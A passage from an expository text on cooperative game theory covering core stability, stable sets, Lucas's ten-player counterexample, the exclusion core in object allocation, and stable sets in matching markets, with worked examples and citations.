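To see why, suppose that the lowest payoff player i gets in the core is m, and that i would get less than m alone. Let x be a core member that gives i exactly m. Taking a small amount from i and sharing it among all the other players gives an imputation y outside the core. Suppose that a core member z dominates y via the coalition S.

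- S includes someone other than i, because z gives i at least m and i cannot secure that alone.
- Every such member gets more in z than in y, and therefore more than in x.
- If i belongs to S, i gets at least m in z, which is no less than in x.

So z gives S more than x(S), which is at least v(S), and S cannot obtain its payoffs in z on its own. In the flow game, (2, 5, 5) comes from the core member (4, 4, 4) in this way, by taking 2 units from a and giving 1 each to b and c.

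By Shapley's theorem on preimputations, Gillies's condition also means that a core that is stable among the imputations is stable among the preimputations too.

### The same core in two different games

Grabisch and Sudhölter point out that two games can have the same core, yet that core may be stable in only one of them. Let v(S) = |S| − 1 for three players, where |S| is the number of players in S. A single player is then worth 0, a pair 1 and all three 2. This is the game with pairs worth 10, with all values divided by 10, so its core is stable and contains the imputations that give nobody more than 1.

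If v({1}) is lowered to −1, so that player 1 would lose a unit by acting alone, the core does not change. The inequalities for the pairs still limit players 2 and 3 to 1 each, which leaves player 1 with at least 0. But there are new imputations, such as (−0.5, 1.25, 1.25), which player 1 could have refused in the original game by acting alone and getting 0. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} each get 0.75 and could get 1, but no core member gives player 2 or player 3 more than 1, and both already have 1.25. Player 1 cannot object alone either, since −0.5 is better than −1. No core member dominates this imputation, so the core is no longer stable.

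The reverse change would make the core of the flow game stable. If a could carry 4 units alone, the core would stay the same, but (2, 5, 5) would no longer be an imputation.

For some cores, the shape does settle the question. Grabisch and Sudhölter give a five-player example that one can read as a market for gloves. Player 1 owns two left gloves, player 2 owns one left glove, and players 3, 4 and 5 own one right glove each. A coalition is worth the number of pairs it can make up. The core consists of the vectors

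(2 − 2t, 1 − t, t, t, t) with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1,

where t is the price of a right glove and 1 − t the price of a left one.

In the imputation (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), players 1, 3 and 5 get 1.5 in total but can make two pairs. Player 1 gains only if t is below 1/2, and player 3 gains only if t is above 1/2, so no core member dominates the imputation via {1,3,5}. The same holds for {1,4,5}, and no other coalition gets less than it can make. Each player gets 0, which is what they can get alone, at one end of this core or the other, but the core is still unstable, so Gillies's condition is not sufficient.

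No other game with this core has a stable core either. The glove game is exact, meaning that each coalition's worth equals the smallest total its members get anywhere in the core. If any game with a given core has a stable core, so does the exact game with that core. Exact games with up to four players always have stable cores, so an example of this kind needs at least five players.

The strict improvement condition also matters here. If a coalition could object when one member gained and the others got the same, (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) would dominate (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0) via {1,3,5}. Grabisch and Sudhölter show that the core of the glove game is stable under this weaker relation.

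### Conditions that guarantee a stable core

Three well-known conditions are each sufficient for a non-empty, stable core. From the strongest to the weakest, they are:

- Convexity: v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all coalitions S and T, including those that overlap.
- A large core: whenever a payoff vector gives every coalition at least its worth, even at a total cost above v(N), some core member gives no player more than that vector does.
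- Extendability: for every coalition S, each core member of the game restricted to S is part of some core member of the whole game.

The flow game meets none of these conditions. It is not convex, because {a,b} and {a,c} have a total worth of 16, while N and {a} have a total worth of 12. Its core is not large, because (0, 8, 8) gives every coalition at least its worth, but every core member gives a at least 4. It is not extendable, because a and b could split their 8 units as (2, 6) on their own, but no core member gives b 6.

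The proof that extendability is sufficient uses the usual construction of a dominating vector. Take a vector y outside the core and choose a coalition S that gets less than its worth in y but contains no smaller coalition that does. Divide the shortfall of S equally among its members. They now have v(S) in total, and every smaller coalition inside S has more than it had in y, which was already at least its worth. Their payoffs therefore form a core member of the game restricted to S. Extendability means that these payoffs are part of a core member of the whole game, which dominates y via S.

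Some assignment games have stable cores without being extendable. In an assignment game, buyers and sellers trade in pairs, and a matrix records how much each possible pair would gain. If one side is smaller, adding rows or columns of zeros makes the matrix square, and its rows and columns can then be ordered so that the best matching lies on the diagonal. This matrix has a dominant diagonal if each diagonal entry is at least as large as every other entry in its row and column. As Grabisch and Sudhölter report, Solymosi and Raghavan proved in 2001 that the core of an assignment game is stable exactly when the diagonal is dominant.

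The earlier house sale fails this test. In thousands of dollars, the seller and the second buyer can together gain 50, and the seller and the first buyer can together gain 25. The best matching leaves the first buyer without a house, so this buyer's diagonal entry is 0, which is less than 25. The diagonal would become dominant if there were a second seller who could gain 25 together with the first buyer and nothing with the second. The first buyer would then have an alternative as good as the first seller's house, so the first seller could no longer count on competition between the buyers to raise the price.

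A dominant diagonal means that each buyer and each seller gains nothing in at least one core allocation, as Gillies's condition requires. For example, if every buyer takes the full gain of their pair in the best matching, the sellers get nothing, and this division is in the core because no other pair can gain more than its buyer already gets.

Any core also becomes stable if v(N) rises far enough while the other worths stay fixed. In the flow game, the critical value is 16. Below 16, every core allocation gives player a at least 16 − v(N), which is more than a can get alone. From 16 upwards, the game is convex. Grabisch and Sudhölter note that nobody knows whether every game has a single critical value.

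### Outvoting, a transitive part of domination

Grabisch and Sudhölter found a necessary and sufficient condition for core stability in games in general. They started from the work of Tatiana Kulakovskaja, who published a short note on the problem in 1971 and completed a thesis on it in Leningrad in 1973. Sudhölter found a counterexample to her published theorem, but her approach still worked. She had replaced domination with a narrower, transitive relation under which the core is stable exactly when it is stable under domination.

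Grabisch and Sudhölter call their version of this relation outvoting. Let F be the coalitions, other than N, that get exactly their worth in at least one core member. (A shorter list is often enough.) A vector x outvotes y via a coalition P in F if

- x dominates y via P, and
- x(T) ≥ v(T) for every coalition T in F that is not contained in P.

The second requirement makes x acceptable to the players outside P. In the flow game, (2.5, 5.5, 4) dominates (2, 5, 5) via {a,b} but does not outvote it, because it gives {a,c} only 6.5, less than the 8 that pair can carry.

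To check transitivity, suppose that x outvotes y via P and y outvotes z via Q. Then P gets less than its worth in y, since y(P) < x(P) ≤ v(P). But y gives every coalition in F at least its worth unless that coalition lies inside Q, so P must lie inside Q. The members of P therefore gain in both steps, and x outvotes z via P. Because P lies inside Q, the new coalition cannot bring in a player whom the last one left out, as happened at each step in the cycles of domination described earlier.

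A preimputation is maximal if no preimputation outvotes it. In a game with a non-empty core, every core member is maximal, because outvoting requires domination and nothing dominates a core member. A core member that dominates y also outvotes y, because it gives every coalition at least its worth. For each preimputation that is not maximal, some maximal one outvotes it. The core is therefore stable exactly when it contains every maximal preimputation. The flow game's core is not stable, because (2, 5, 5) is maximal and lies outside it.

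Grabisch and Sudhölter do not recommend the maximal preimputations as a solution. If three players divide 1, any pair is worth 0.6, and F includes every coalition except N, then a preimputation that gives two players at least 0.4 each is maximal. One such preimputation is (5, 5, −9), which the third player would not accept.

### Two rounds of balancedness

Testing stability directly would mean taking each of the infinitely many vectors y outside the core and searching the core for a vector that dominates it. Grabisch and Sudhölter replace both infinite searches, over y and over the core, with finite lists of inequalities.

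The first round fixes a vector y and a coalition S and asks whether any preimputation x outvotes y via S. Such an x has to satisfy a set of lower limits:

- xᵢ > yᵢ for every member i of S;
- x(N∖S) ≥ v(N) − v(S), which is another way of writing that S can afford x;
- x(T) ≥ v(T) for every T in F that is not contained in S.

These limits resemble the core inequalities, so the linear-programming argument behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem applies again. The limits are compatible with a total of v(N) exactly when

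Σ λ_{i} yᵢ + Σ λ_T v(T) < v(N)

for every minimal balanced collection made up of at least one single member of S and any of the other coalitions listed above. In the second sum, N∖S counts as v(N) − v(S).

In the flow game, let S be {a,b}. One of the relevant collections consists of {b} and {a,c}, each with a weight of 1, and its inequality is y_b + 8 < 12. So a core member can dominate y through {a,b} only if b gets less than 4 in y. By the same reasoning, a core member can dominate y through {a,c} only if c gets less than 4.

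The second round deals with all the vectors y at once. It sorts the preimputations outside the core into a finite number of groups, according to which coalitions in F get less than their worth. Within a group, only those coalitions can object, and each has its own inequalities from the first round. A vector is maximal if, for each of these coalitions, it fails at least one of the coalition's inequalities. So the test picks one inequality for each coalition and checks whether any vector in the group fails all the inequalities picked. This is again a system of linear inequalities, now with y as the unknown, and a second use of duality reduces it to a finite number of checks. Because the inequalities picked can weight players' payoffs differently, this round needs balanced sets of general vectors instead of balanced collections of coalitions.

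The core is stable exactly when no group contains a maximal vector, whichever inequalities the test uses. In one group in the flow game, {a,b} and {a,c} are the only coalitions with a shortfall, so each gets less than 8 of the 12 units. That leaves more than 4 units for c and more than 4 for b, respectively. Every vector y in the group therefore fails both y_b < 4 and y_c < 4, and no core member dominates it.

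If exactly two coalitions in F have a shortfall at y, and together they include every player, then no core member dominates y. Suppose a core member dominated y via one of them. The players outside that coalition would lose in total exactly what its members gained. All these losers belong to the other coalition, but at least one of the winners does not, so the other coalition would get even less than at y. It already had less than its worth at y, so the dominating vector could not be in the core.

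Grabisch and Sudhölter do not know whether any of the checks on their list are redundant. One of the conditions uses a strict inequality, and they have found no example where the strictness matters, so they also do not know whether a game that is the limit of games with stable cores must have a stable core itself.

### What the test costs in practice

Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2022), in *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections*, turned the test into a computer program. The program first lists the minimal balanced collections, adding one player at a time by a method Bezalel Peleg published in 1965. These collections depend only on the number of players, so one list works for every game of that size. There are 6 minimal balanced collections for three players, 42 for four, 1,292 for five and about 200,000 for six. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*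 (2024) reports that the complete lists now extend to seven players.

They are unlikely to extend much further. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, proved that the number of minimal balanced collections for n players approaches

2^(n² − n + 1) / n!

as n grows. The formula is accurate only for large n, and for six players it gives about 3 million, some fifteen times the true number. But it does show the rate of growth. Adding one player to a large group of n multiplies the number of collections by roughly 4ⁿ/(n + 1), which for n = 10 is about 95,000.

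The second round can become too slow long before this limit. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, Laplace Mermoud and colleagues needed only 0.1 seconds to reject a four-player game in which every trio is worth 0.6 and all four players together are worth 1, because the shortcut with two coalitions applies. The glove game took 1.5 seconds. A six-player game took 18 minutes, and generating the balanced collections took only 43 seconds of that.

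They then raised v(N) in the glove game from 3 to 3.1, which increased the number of groups to check from 7 to 51. The largest group had six coalitions with a shortfall. They estimated that checking this group alone would take more than 200 hours, because the program has to try every way of picking one inequality for each of the six coalitions. A finite test can therefore be impractical even for five players, and the simpler conditions remain useful because they can settle many games without the test.

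### A modified relation for allocating objects

Core stability also arises for domination relations that change what a coalition is allowed to do. In *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core*, Klaus, Chen and Triêu (2026) study how to allocate objects such as houses when agents cannot exchange money and each receives at most one object.

The ordinary core can include wasteful allocations in this setting. Suppose agent 1 owns houses a and b and lives in a, its favourite, while b is empty and agents 2 and 3 have no house. Only a coalition that includes agent 1 can assign b, and agent 1 cannot gain, so no other allocation dominates this one, even though agent 2 or 3 could move into b without making anyone worse off.

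In 2019, Balbuzanov and Kotowski proposed treating ownership as a right to exclude others. An allocation exclusion-dominates the current one via a coalition S if every member of S strictly prefers it and every outsider it makes worse off currently occupies an object from which S can evict people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's relation has the same improvement condition, but it requires that S be able to achieve its part of the new allocation on its own, where exclusion domination relies on eviction rights. Agent 2 can now object to an allocation that leaves the house empty, because moving in harms nobody. The exclusion core consists of the allocations that no other allocation exclusion-dominates.

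Eviction rights can form chains. A coalition can evict people from the objects its members own, and it also controls the objects owned by anyone it can evict. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c but occupy c, a and b respectively. The power to evict agent 2 from a gives agent 1 control of b, and the power to evict agent 3 from b then gives agent 1 control of c. A coalition's power thus depends on who currently occupies what, whereas affordability depends only on the proposed payoffs and the game.

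Klaus and colleagues prove that the exclusion core is a stable set for this relation whenever each object belongs either to one agent or to everyone. Their proof starts with any allocation outside the exclusion core and constructs one inside it that exclusion-dominates the first. Each agent points to their favourite object. Each privately owned object points to its owner, each occupied public object to its occupant in the starting allocation, and each empty public object to the agent who comes first in some fixed order. Agents on a closed loop take the objects they point to and leave, and the others repeat the procedure with what remains. The exclusion core is also stable when all the objects have the same set of owners.

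When different groups own different objects, the result can fail. In an example by Jacob Coreno, agent 1 owns a, agents 2 and 3 jointly own b, and agents 4 and 5 jointly own c. Agents 2 and 3 both like c best, then a, then b. Agent 1 wants only c, agent 4 only b, and agent 5 only a. The example has a cycle of four allocations:

| Allocation | Who gets a | Who gets b | Who gets c | Coalition that moves to the next allocation |
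|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 3 | {1,2,4} |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 1 | {2,3,5} |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 2 | {1,3,4} |
| Fourth | 3 | 4 | 1 | {2,3,5}, back to the first |

In the first move, agent 1 evicts agent 5 from a. Agents 4 and 5 together control c, so the coalition can also evict agent 3. Agent 1 then takes c, agent 2 takes a and agent 4 takes b, and all three are better off.

Each of the four allocations is exclusion-dominated only by the next one in the cycle. The exclusion core contains seven other allocations, but none of them exclusion-dominates any of the four, so the core is not externally stable. Unlike the majority game, which has a cycle and an empty core, this example has a nonempty core that the players cannot reach from the cycle. Klaus and colleagues checked all 136 allocations and found that these four are the only ones from which no sequence of objections leads to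 the exclusion core.

Joint ownership by part of the group does not always cause this problem. If there are three agents and two objects, one owned jointly by two of the agents and the other public, the exclusion core is stable whatever the agents prefer.

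## Whether a stable set exists and whether it is unique

Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that a game could have many stable sets, but they allowed "no concessions as regards existence" (section 4.6.3 of their book). They had no general proof that a stable set exists, but they had found one in every case they had considered. Ray and Vohra presume that von Neumann and Morgenstern were thinking of games with transferable payoff, because a counterexample is easy to find without transfers.

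Suppose that three players can form one pair and that each pair's division of its payoff is fixed. In each of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), the first player listed gets 3 and the second gets 2. The player left out gets nothing. Then (2, 3) dominates (1, 2), (3, 1) dominates (2, 3), and (1, 2) dominates (3, 1). These three pairings are the only efficient outcomes, so the cycle leaves no stable set. In the majority game, transfers add other divisions of the dollar, and some of those form stable sets. Whether transfers always make a stable set possible remained unknown for more than twenty years.

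### Small symmetric games

*Stable Sets for Symmetric, n-Person Cooperative Games* (Muto, 1978) reviews the stable sets of a game in which three players divide one dollar, each pair is worth q, and a single player is worth nothing. If q is at most 1/2, the core is a stable set. If q is larger, one stable set consists of the core, if it is nonempty, together with the imputations in which two players get equal amounts of at least 1 − q and the third gets at most 1 − q.

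With q = 0.8 the core is empty, and the set contains the payoffs (a, a, 1 − 2a), in any order, for a between 0.4 and 0.5. If an imputation gives two players less than 0.4 each, the member that pays both of them 0.4 dominates it. Otherwise two players get at least 0.4 each, and unless they get equal amounts, the poorer of them can object with the third player. For example, (0.44, 0.44, 0.12) dominates (0.5, 0.42, 0.08) via {2,3}.

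Other stable sets are more sensitive to q. The majority game, where q = 1, has stable sets in which player 1 gets a fixed amount and the others divide the rest. Muto finds that the set giving player 1 a fixed 1 − q is stable only if q exceeds 3/4. With q = 0.7, player 1 would always get 0.3, and no member of the set would dominate (0, 1/2, 1/2). Players 1 and 2, for instance, would need more than 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, but they can secure only 0.7.

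When four players vote and three votes are needed to win, one stable set contains every imputation that gives two players a each and the other two b each, where a + b = 1/2. Between any two of these imputations, at most two players gain, so neither dominates the other. Suppose y is any imputation outside this set, with the players numbered so that y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ y₃ ≥ y₄. Then y₂ + y₄ is less than 1/2, so we can choose a greater than y₂ and b greater than y₄ with a + b = 1/2. Giving a to players 2 and 3 and b to players 1 and 4 makes players 2, 3 and 4 better off, and they have the three votes needed for this imputation to dominate y.

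### Lucas's ten-player game

William Lucas published a game without a stable set in *A game with no solution* (1968) and the full proof in *The proof that a game may not have a solution* (1969). It has ten players and these worths:

| Coalitions | Worth |
|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {9,10} | 1 |
| {1,3,7}, {1,3,9}, {1,5,7}, {1,5,9}, {3,5,7}, {3,5,9} | 2 |
| {1,4,7,9}, {3,6,7,9}, {2,5,7,9} | 2 |
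| {1,3,7,9}, {1,5,7,9}, {3,5,7,9} | 3 |
| {1,3,5,7,9} | 4 |
| All ten players | 5 |
| Every other coalition | 0 |

The list is not superadditive, since {1,2} and {3,4} are each worth 1 but their union is worth 0. Shapley and Shubik note that one can raise each coalition's worth to the most its members could get by splitting up. This makes the game superadditive without changing any domination.

The core consists of the imputations that give each of the five pairs in the first row exactly 1 and the odd-numbered players at least 4 in total. Every stable set contains the core. Any imputation that gives one of these pairs less than 1 is dominated by a core member that gives that pair 1, divided so that both players gain, and gives 1 to each odd-numbered player in the other pairs. Because the total is 5, a pair can get more than 1 only if another gets less. A stable set can therefore contain only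 imputations that give each pair exactly 1.

The payoffs of players 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 determine such an imputation. For example, in (0.8, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1), player 2 gets the remaining 0.2 of the first pair's payoff, players 4 and 6 get nothing, and players 8 and 10 get 0.9 each.

Three regions prevent a stable set from existing. In region E₁, player 1 gets less than 1, players 3 and 5 get 1 each, and players 7 and 9 together get less than 1. Region E₃ swaps the roles of players 1 and 3, and region E₅ swaps the roles of players 1 and 5.

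Suppose a member of a stable set dominates an imputation in E₁. The dominating coalition cannot include player 3 or 5, because both already get 1, the most that any member can give them. Among the other coalitions, only {1,4,7,9} gets less than its worth, which is 2. Player 4 gets nothing in E₁, so the dominating imputation must give player 4 a positive amount and player 3 less than 1. It cannot be in the core, because any core imputation that gives player 4 a positive amount gives {1,4,7,9} more than 2 in total. If it gives players 1 and 5 both 1, it lies in E₃. If it gives either of them less than 1, one can check that some core imputation dominates it, so no stable set contains it.

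So among the imputations a stable set could contain, only those in E₃ dominate anything in E₁. By the same reasoning, only E₅ can answer E₃, via {3,6,7,9}, and only E₁ can answer E₅, via {2,5,7,9}. Here is one such sequence:

| Vector | Payoffs of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Region | Dominates the vector above via | That coalition's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | E₁ | | |
| y | 1, 0.8, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | E₃ | {1,4,7,9} | 1.6 |
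| z | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | E₅ | {3,6,7,9} | 1.8 |
| w | 0.8, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4 | E₁ | {2,5,7,9} | 2 |
| u | 1, 0.9, 1, 0.45, 0.45 | E₃ | {1,4,7,9} | 2 |

Suppose that V is a stable set. It must contain an imputation from at least one of the three regions, since no other member of V could dominate the imputations there. The regions are symmetric, so we can assume that V contains some x in E₁.

1. Choose a y in E₃ that dominates x. Internal stability keeps y out of V.
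2. Some member z of V must therefore dominate y, and z must lie in E₅.
3. Choose a w in E₁ that dominates z. Internal stability keeps w out of V.
4. Some member u of V must therefore dominate w, and u must lie in E₃.

But u also dominates x via the coalition {1,4,7,9}. All four players get more in u than in x, since players 7 and 9 have gained at every step, player 1 now gets 1, and player 4 gets a positive amount instead of nothing. The coalition can obtain its total payoff in u on its own, because u dominates w via the same coalition. Since u and x both belong to V, V is not stable.

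Nisan compares this to a game of hot potato. Players 1, 3 and 5 keep passing the payoff below 1 among themselves. Because players 7 and 9 gain with every pass, the sequence never returns to an earlier imputation. It moves through three regions in turn, but no three imputations form a cycle.

Shapley and Shubik built an ordinary market from the counterexample. Ten traders exchange ten divisible goods and money, and all have the same continuous, concave utility function. In another version, 18 production processes turn ten raw materials into one consumer good. They looked for an outward sign distinguishing such markets from the usual models and found none.

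Lucas's game has no stable set, but its core is nonempty. Lucas and Rabie's *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* (1982) shows that some games with 14 or more players have no stable set and an empty core. All of these counterexamples have at least ten players, so they do not settle whether a stable set always exists in games with five to nine.

### How varied stable sets can be

If a game's core is stable, it is the game's only stable set, but a game can also have a unique stable set when its core is not stable. Lucas (1967), in *A Counterexample in Game Theory*, gives a five-player game whose only stable set is strictly larger than its core. This refuted two conjectures that Shapley had stated at a Princeton conference in 1953. The core is always convex, which means that it contains every average of two of its members. A unique stable set can be nonconvex, as in the eight-player game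 described in *Games with Unique Solutions That Are Nonconvex* (1969).

Requiring equal treatment of equal players does not always select a stable set. It does in the majority game, where the three even splits treat the players alike and the discriminatory sets do not. However, *On Solutions for n-Person Games* (1968) describes an eight-player game in which no stable set has the symmetry of the characteristic function. Shapley and Shubik add that this game has infinitely many stable sets.

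Shapley had shown in the 1950s that a stable set can contain an arbitrary closed set of points on a line as a separate piece. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least two of players 1, 2 and 3 as well as all the other players, and is worth nothing otherwise. With four players, consider a line of imputations that give player 1 nothing and players 2 and 3 equal amounts. Any closed set of points on this line can be extended to a stable set by adding only imputations some distance away. A stable set therefore need not have a short description.

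### The difficulty of finding one

Aumann complained in 1987 that beyond a few elementary facts, such as that every stable set contains the core, "there is no theory, no tools, certainly no algorithms". Karmokar and Mishra quote his related remark that each new class of games requires "a new tour de force of mathematical reasoning". The proofs above fit that description, since each relies on details of its own game and provides no method for treating the next one.

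In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) raise the question of whether any algorithm could decide if a given game has a stable set. They study games in which the players are the nodes of a graph and a coalition's worth is the total weight of the edges between its members. They prove that the core is easy to characterize when such a game is convex and intractable otherwise. About the stable set, they write in the abstract only that they "point out that its existence may not even be decidable". This raises the possibility of undecidability without proving it, though later papers sometimes cite it as a proven result.

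Deciding whether a game has any stable set is plausibly harder than deciding whether its core is stable. A finite set of inequalities is enough to decide whether the core is stable, because one only has to consider payoff vectors, each a finite list of numbers. The existence question requires considering all sets of payoff vectors, including ones as irregular as Shapley's.

A finite problem avoids this obstacle because one can in principle test every set of outcomes, but solving it may still take too long. *Internal Closedness and von Neumann-Morgenstern Stability in Matching Theory* proves that finding a stable set, or establishing that there is none, is co-NP-hard in roommate problems, where any two people may pair up. A fast method for this task would yield fast methods for every problem in which a "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof.

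The proof uses a set of matchings, S, built from the pairs that occur in at least one undominated matching. An earlier step shows that deciding whether S is stable is co-NP-hard. Any stable set of the kind we want to find must contain all of S, and no stable set strictly contains another. A method for finding such a set therefore returns S if S is stable, and a larger set or nothing if it is not. So a fast method for finding a stable set would also give us a fast way to decide whether S is stable.

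### When the pattern of dominations guarantees existence

If domination has no cycles on a finite set of alternatives, there is exactly one stable set. To find it, we accept every undominated alternative, reject every alternative that an accepted one dominates, and repeat with the alternatives that remain. As long as any remain, at least one of them is not dominated by any of the others, so the procedure ends with every alternative either accepted or rejected. The accepted alternatives form the stable set.

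A finite set in which domination has no cycles has exactly one stable set. In chapter XII of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern treat domination as an abstract relation and extend this result to infinite sets with no endless chain of dominations. Richardson showed in 1953 that a finite set with cycles still has a stable set if every cycle has an even number of steps, but there may be more than one. If four alternatives dominate one another in a circle, for example, either pair of opposite alternatives is stable. A circle of three has no stable set, but adding a fourth alternative that dominates one of the three creates one. It contains the new alternative and, of the two that the new one does not dominate, the one that dominates the other. Odd cycles therefore do not always rule out a stable set, as the majority game also shows.

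Lucas's three regions show why the condition on endless chains matters. Domination has no cycles within them, but the sequence x, y, z, w, u can continue forever as the total payoff of players 7 and 9 approaches 1. The regions exclude the limit because they require that total to be below 1.

On infinite sets, compactness can replace the condition on chains. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them already do. The set of imputations is compact, and the imputations that any given imputation dominates form an open subset of it, because the improvement condition uses strict inequalities. So if every imputation is dominated, finitely many imputations together dominate all of them, including one another. Moving repeatedly from one imputation in this finite list to another that dominates it eventually leads back to an earlier one, so the game has a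 cycle.

*Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* uses this argument in its theorem on undominated elements and proves a converse. Under its technical conditions, if the undominated elements exist and form a stable set, then the alternatives have a compact topology that fits the relation.

### Matching workers with firms

In a one-to-one matching market, each firm hires at most one worker, nobody can transfer payoff, and everyone strictly ranks their possible partners. Ehlers (2007) studied the stable sets of these markets. Wako (2010) proved that each market has exactly one, even though dominations can form cycles, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding it.

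A small market shows why a stable set can be larger than the core. Worker 1 prefers firm B to firm A, worker 2 prefers A to B, and worker 3 prefers A to firm C. Firm A ranks the workers 1, 3, 2, firm B prefers worker 2 to worker 1, and firm C accepts only worker 3. No one accepts a partner not listed here. The only core matching is 1–A, 2–B, 3–C. Workers 1 and 2 would both prefer to swap jobs, which gives 1–B, 2–A, 3–C.

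The core matching does not dominate this exchange, because no worker would gain by reversing it. Worker 3 and firm A can block the exchange by pairing up, but the core matching dominates every matching that pairs them. The core matching and the exchange form the stable set. If worker 3 and firm A removed each other from their lists, both matchings would be in the core.

Lucero Quevedo, Manasero and colleagues (2026), in *A characterization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set in matching markets*, show that this works in general. They remove certain pairs from the preference lists and prove that the core of the reduced market is the stable set of the original one. They find the pairs in two ways:

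- They start from the core matchings that are best for the firms and best for the workers, and record which pairs stop being acceptable to both sides as they work through the other core matchings.
- They use a matching procedure that identifies "interrupter" pairs, which block improvements for others without ending up together. Worker 3 and firm A are such a pair.

They also prove that at most three dominations lead from any matching acceptable to everyone in it to a core matching.

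In Karmokar and Mishra's model, firms hire teams of workers and pay them salaries. Workers may be valuable only in combination, which can leave the core empty. A matching is efficient if it produces the largest total surplus. If only one matching is efficient, the outcomes that use it and give nobody a negative payoff form a stable set. There is usually only one efficient matching, because a tie in total surplus requires an exact coincidence.

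Two outcomes with the same matching never dominate each other in this model, so the set is internally stable. It is also externally stable. The efficient matching produces more in total than any inefficient outcome, so at least one firm and its team in the efficient matching produce more than their combined payoffs in the inefficient outcome. They can divide the excess so that all of them gain. If the other firms keep the surplus of their own teams, the result is an outcome in the set that dominates the inefficient one.

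When several matchings are efficient, there may be no stable set. Karmokar and Mishra give an example with three workers and three firms. Each firm can produce a surplus of 1, but only with its own pair of workers. Any two of these pairs share one worker, so only one firm can operate at a time. If two outcomes have different firms operating, the one that pays the shared worker at least as much dominates the other, unless that worker gets the whole surplus in both.

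A stable set would therefore have two possible forms:

- If only one firm operates in its outcomes, nothing in the set dominates the outcome in which another firm gives the whole surplus to the worker it shares with that firm.
- If two firms operate in different outcomes, the set contains just the two outcomes that give their shared worker everything. Neither dominates an outcome in which the third firm pays both of its workers something.

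Both forms fail because the weak condition creates so many dominations that hardly any two outcomes can belong to the same stable set, as in the version of the majority game where one member of an objecting coalition need not gain.

Other economies with several efficient matchings have stable sets, but these can contain inefficient outcomes, and Karmokar and Mishra give an example that contains only inefficient ones. They exclude such sets by requiring "firm-richness": if a set contains an outcome, it must also contain the outcome with the same matching in which the firms keep all the surplus. If no firm produces the same surplus with two different teams, a firm-rich stable set exists exactly when only one matching is efficient, and it is then unique. Every outcome in this set uses the efficient matching, and the set includes all salaries at which nobody loses.

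### Replacements that always exist

One response to Lucas is to weaken external stability, as Alvin Roth did in 1976 when he proposed the subsolution. Its members do not dominate one another, and they dominate every imputation that dominates one of them, but they need not dominate every other imputation outside the set. Muto reports that Roth proved such a set exists whenever the core is non-empty, so Lucas's game has one.

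Demuynck, Herings, Saulle and Seel (2019), in *The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments*, instead allow the answer to take several steps. Their myopic stable set is a closed set that meets three conditions:

- No coalition gains by moving from a member to an outcome outside the set.
- From any outcome outside, a sequence of moves, each of which benefits those who make it, leads into the set or arbitrarily close to it.
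- No smaller closed set has both properties.

They prove that such a set always exists and that it is unique under mild continuity conditions. In superadditive games with a nonempty core, the set is the core. Lucas's game shows why the extra steps matter. No core member dominates (0.8, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) directly, but one can be reached from it in two steps: (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) dominates it via {1,4,7,9}, and the core member (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) dominates that vector via {1,3,5,7,9}.

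The myopic stable set gives up internal stability. In the majority game, if a move is allowed only from an imputation to one that dominates it, a few moves lead from any imputation to any other in which at least two players get something. The smallest closed set that no move leaves is therefore the whole triangle of imputations. The myopic stable set is unique but excludes no imputations, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had many stable sets, each of which excluded most imputations.

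Nisan keeps single-step domination but drops the assumption that all players consider the same imputations plausible. Each player has a set of plausible imputations and beliefs about what the others would consider plausible if a given imputation were under consideration. A player rules out an imputation x if and only if some coalition could move to an imputation y that dominates x and the player believes every member of that coalition would consider y plausible.

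In Lucas's game, player 1 may then accept less than 1. Player 1 could help move to an imputation in E₃, but might think that player 3 would upset it by moving to E₅. Player 3 may disagree about whether E₅ would last. The players no longer have to agree on one division of the imputations into plausible and implausible, and the proof above shows that such agreement is impossible.

Nisan sketches an existence proof for zero-sum games. The proof first accepts and rejects imputations by the repeated procedure that works for relations without cycles. Any imputation left undecided is dominated by another undecided one. The proof then lets each player consider plausible all the accepted imputations and only one undecided imputation, and chooses the players' beliefs about one another to fit.

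In the majority game, the procedure accepts no imputation, because every imputation is dominated. A player with suitable beliefs about the others can therefore be certain of any single division. Nisan concedes that far too many of these belief systems exist, and that some require players to think the others are grossly mistaken. He suggests that narrowing them down would require probabilities or more knowledge of how the players reason.

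## What the relation assumes about outsiders and about later moves

Roth and Nisan kept the domination relation and changed the conditions that a solution must meet. Other critics object to the relation itself. One complaint is that it lets a coalition decide what everyone else gets. Another, which John Harsanyi raised in 1974, is that it doesn't account for what the other players will do after a coalition's first move.

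### Payoffs that a coalition does not control

The complaint about outsiders runs as follows:

1. When a coalition S objects to y with x, the vector x assigns a payoff to every player, including those outside S.
2. The characteristic function gives S a total of v(S) for its own members and no say over anyone else's payoff.
3. If the players move from y to x because S objected, somebody has set the outsiders' payoffs, and the definition offers no candidate except S.

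In the four-player flow game, for example, a and d can object to (1, 4, 4, 1) with (2, 6, 0, 2), but owning two sets of pipes does not obviously let them take 4 units from c and give 2 of them to b.

A coalition's power depends on the strategies behind the characteristic function. The stricter of the two senses of "can achieve" described earlier, which Aumann calls alpha-effectiveness, requires S to have one joint plan that guarantees its members their payoffs. The looser sense, beta-effectiveness, allows S to choose its plan in reply to the others' plan.

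In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 choose between two joint plans while player 3 chooses left or right, and both sides may randomise. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

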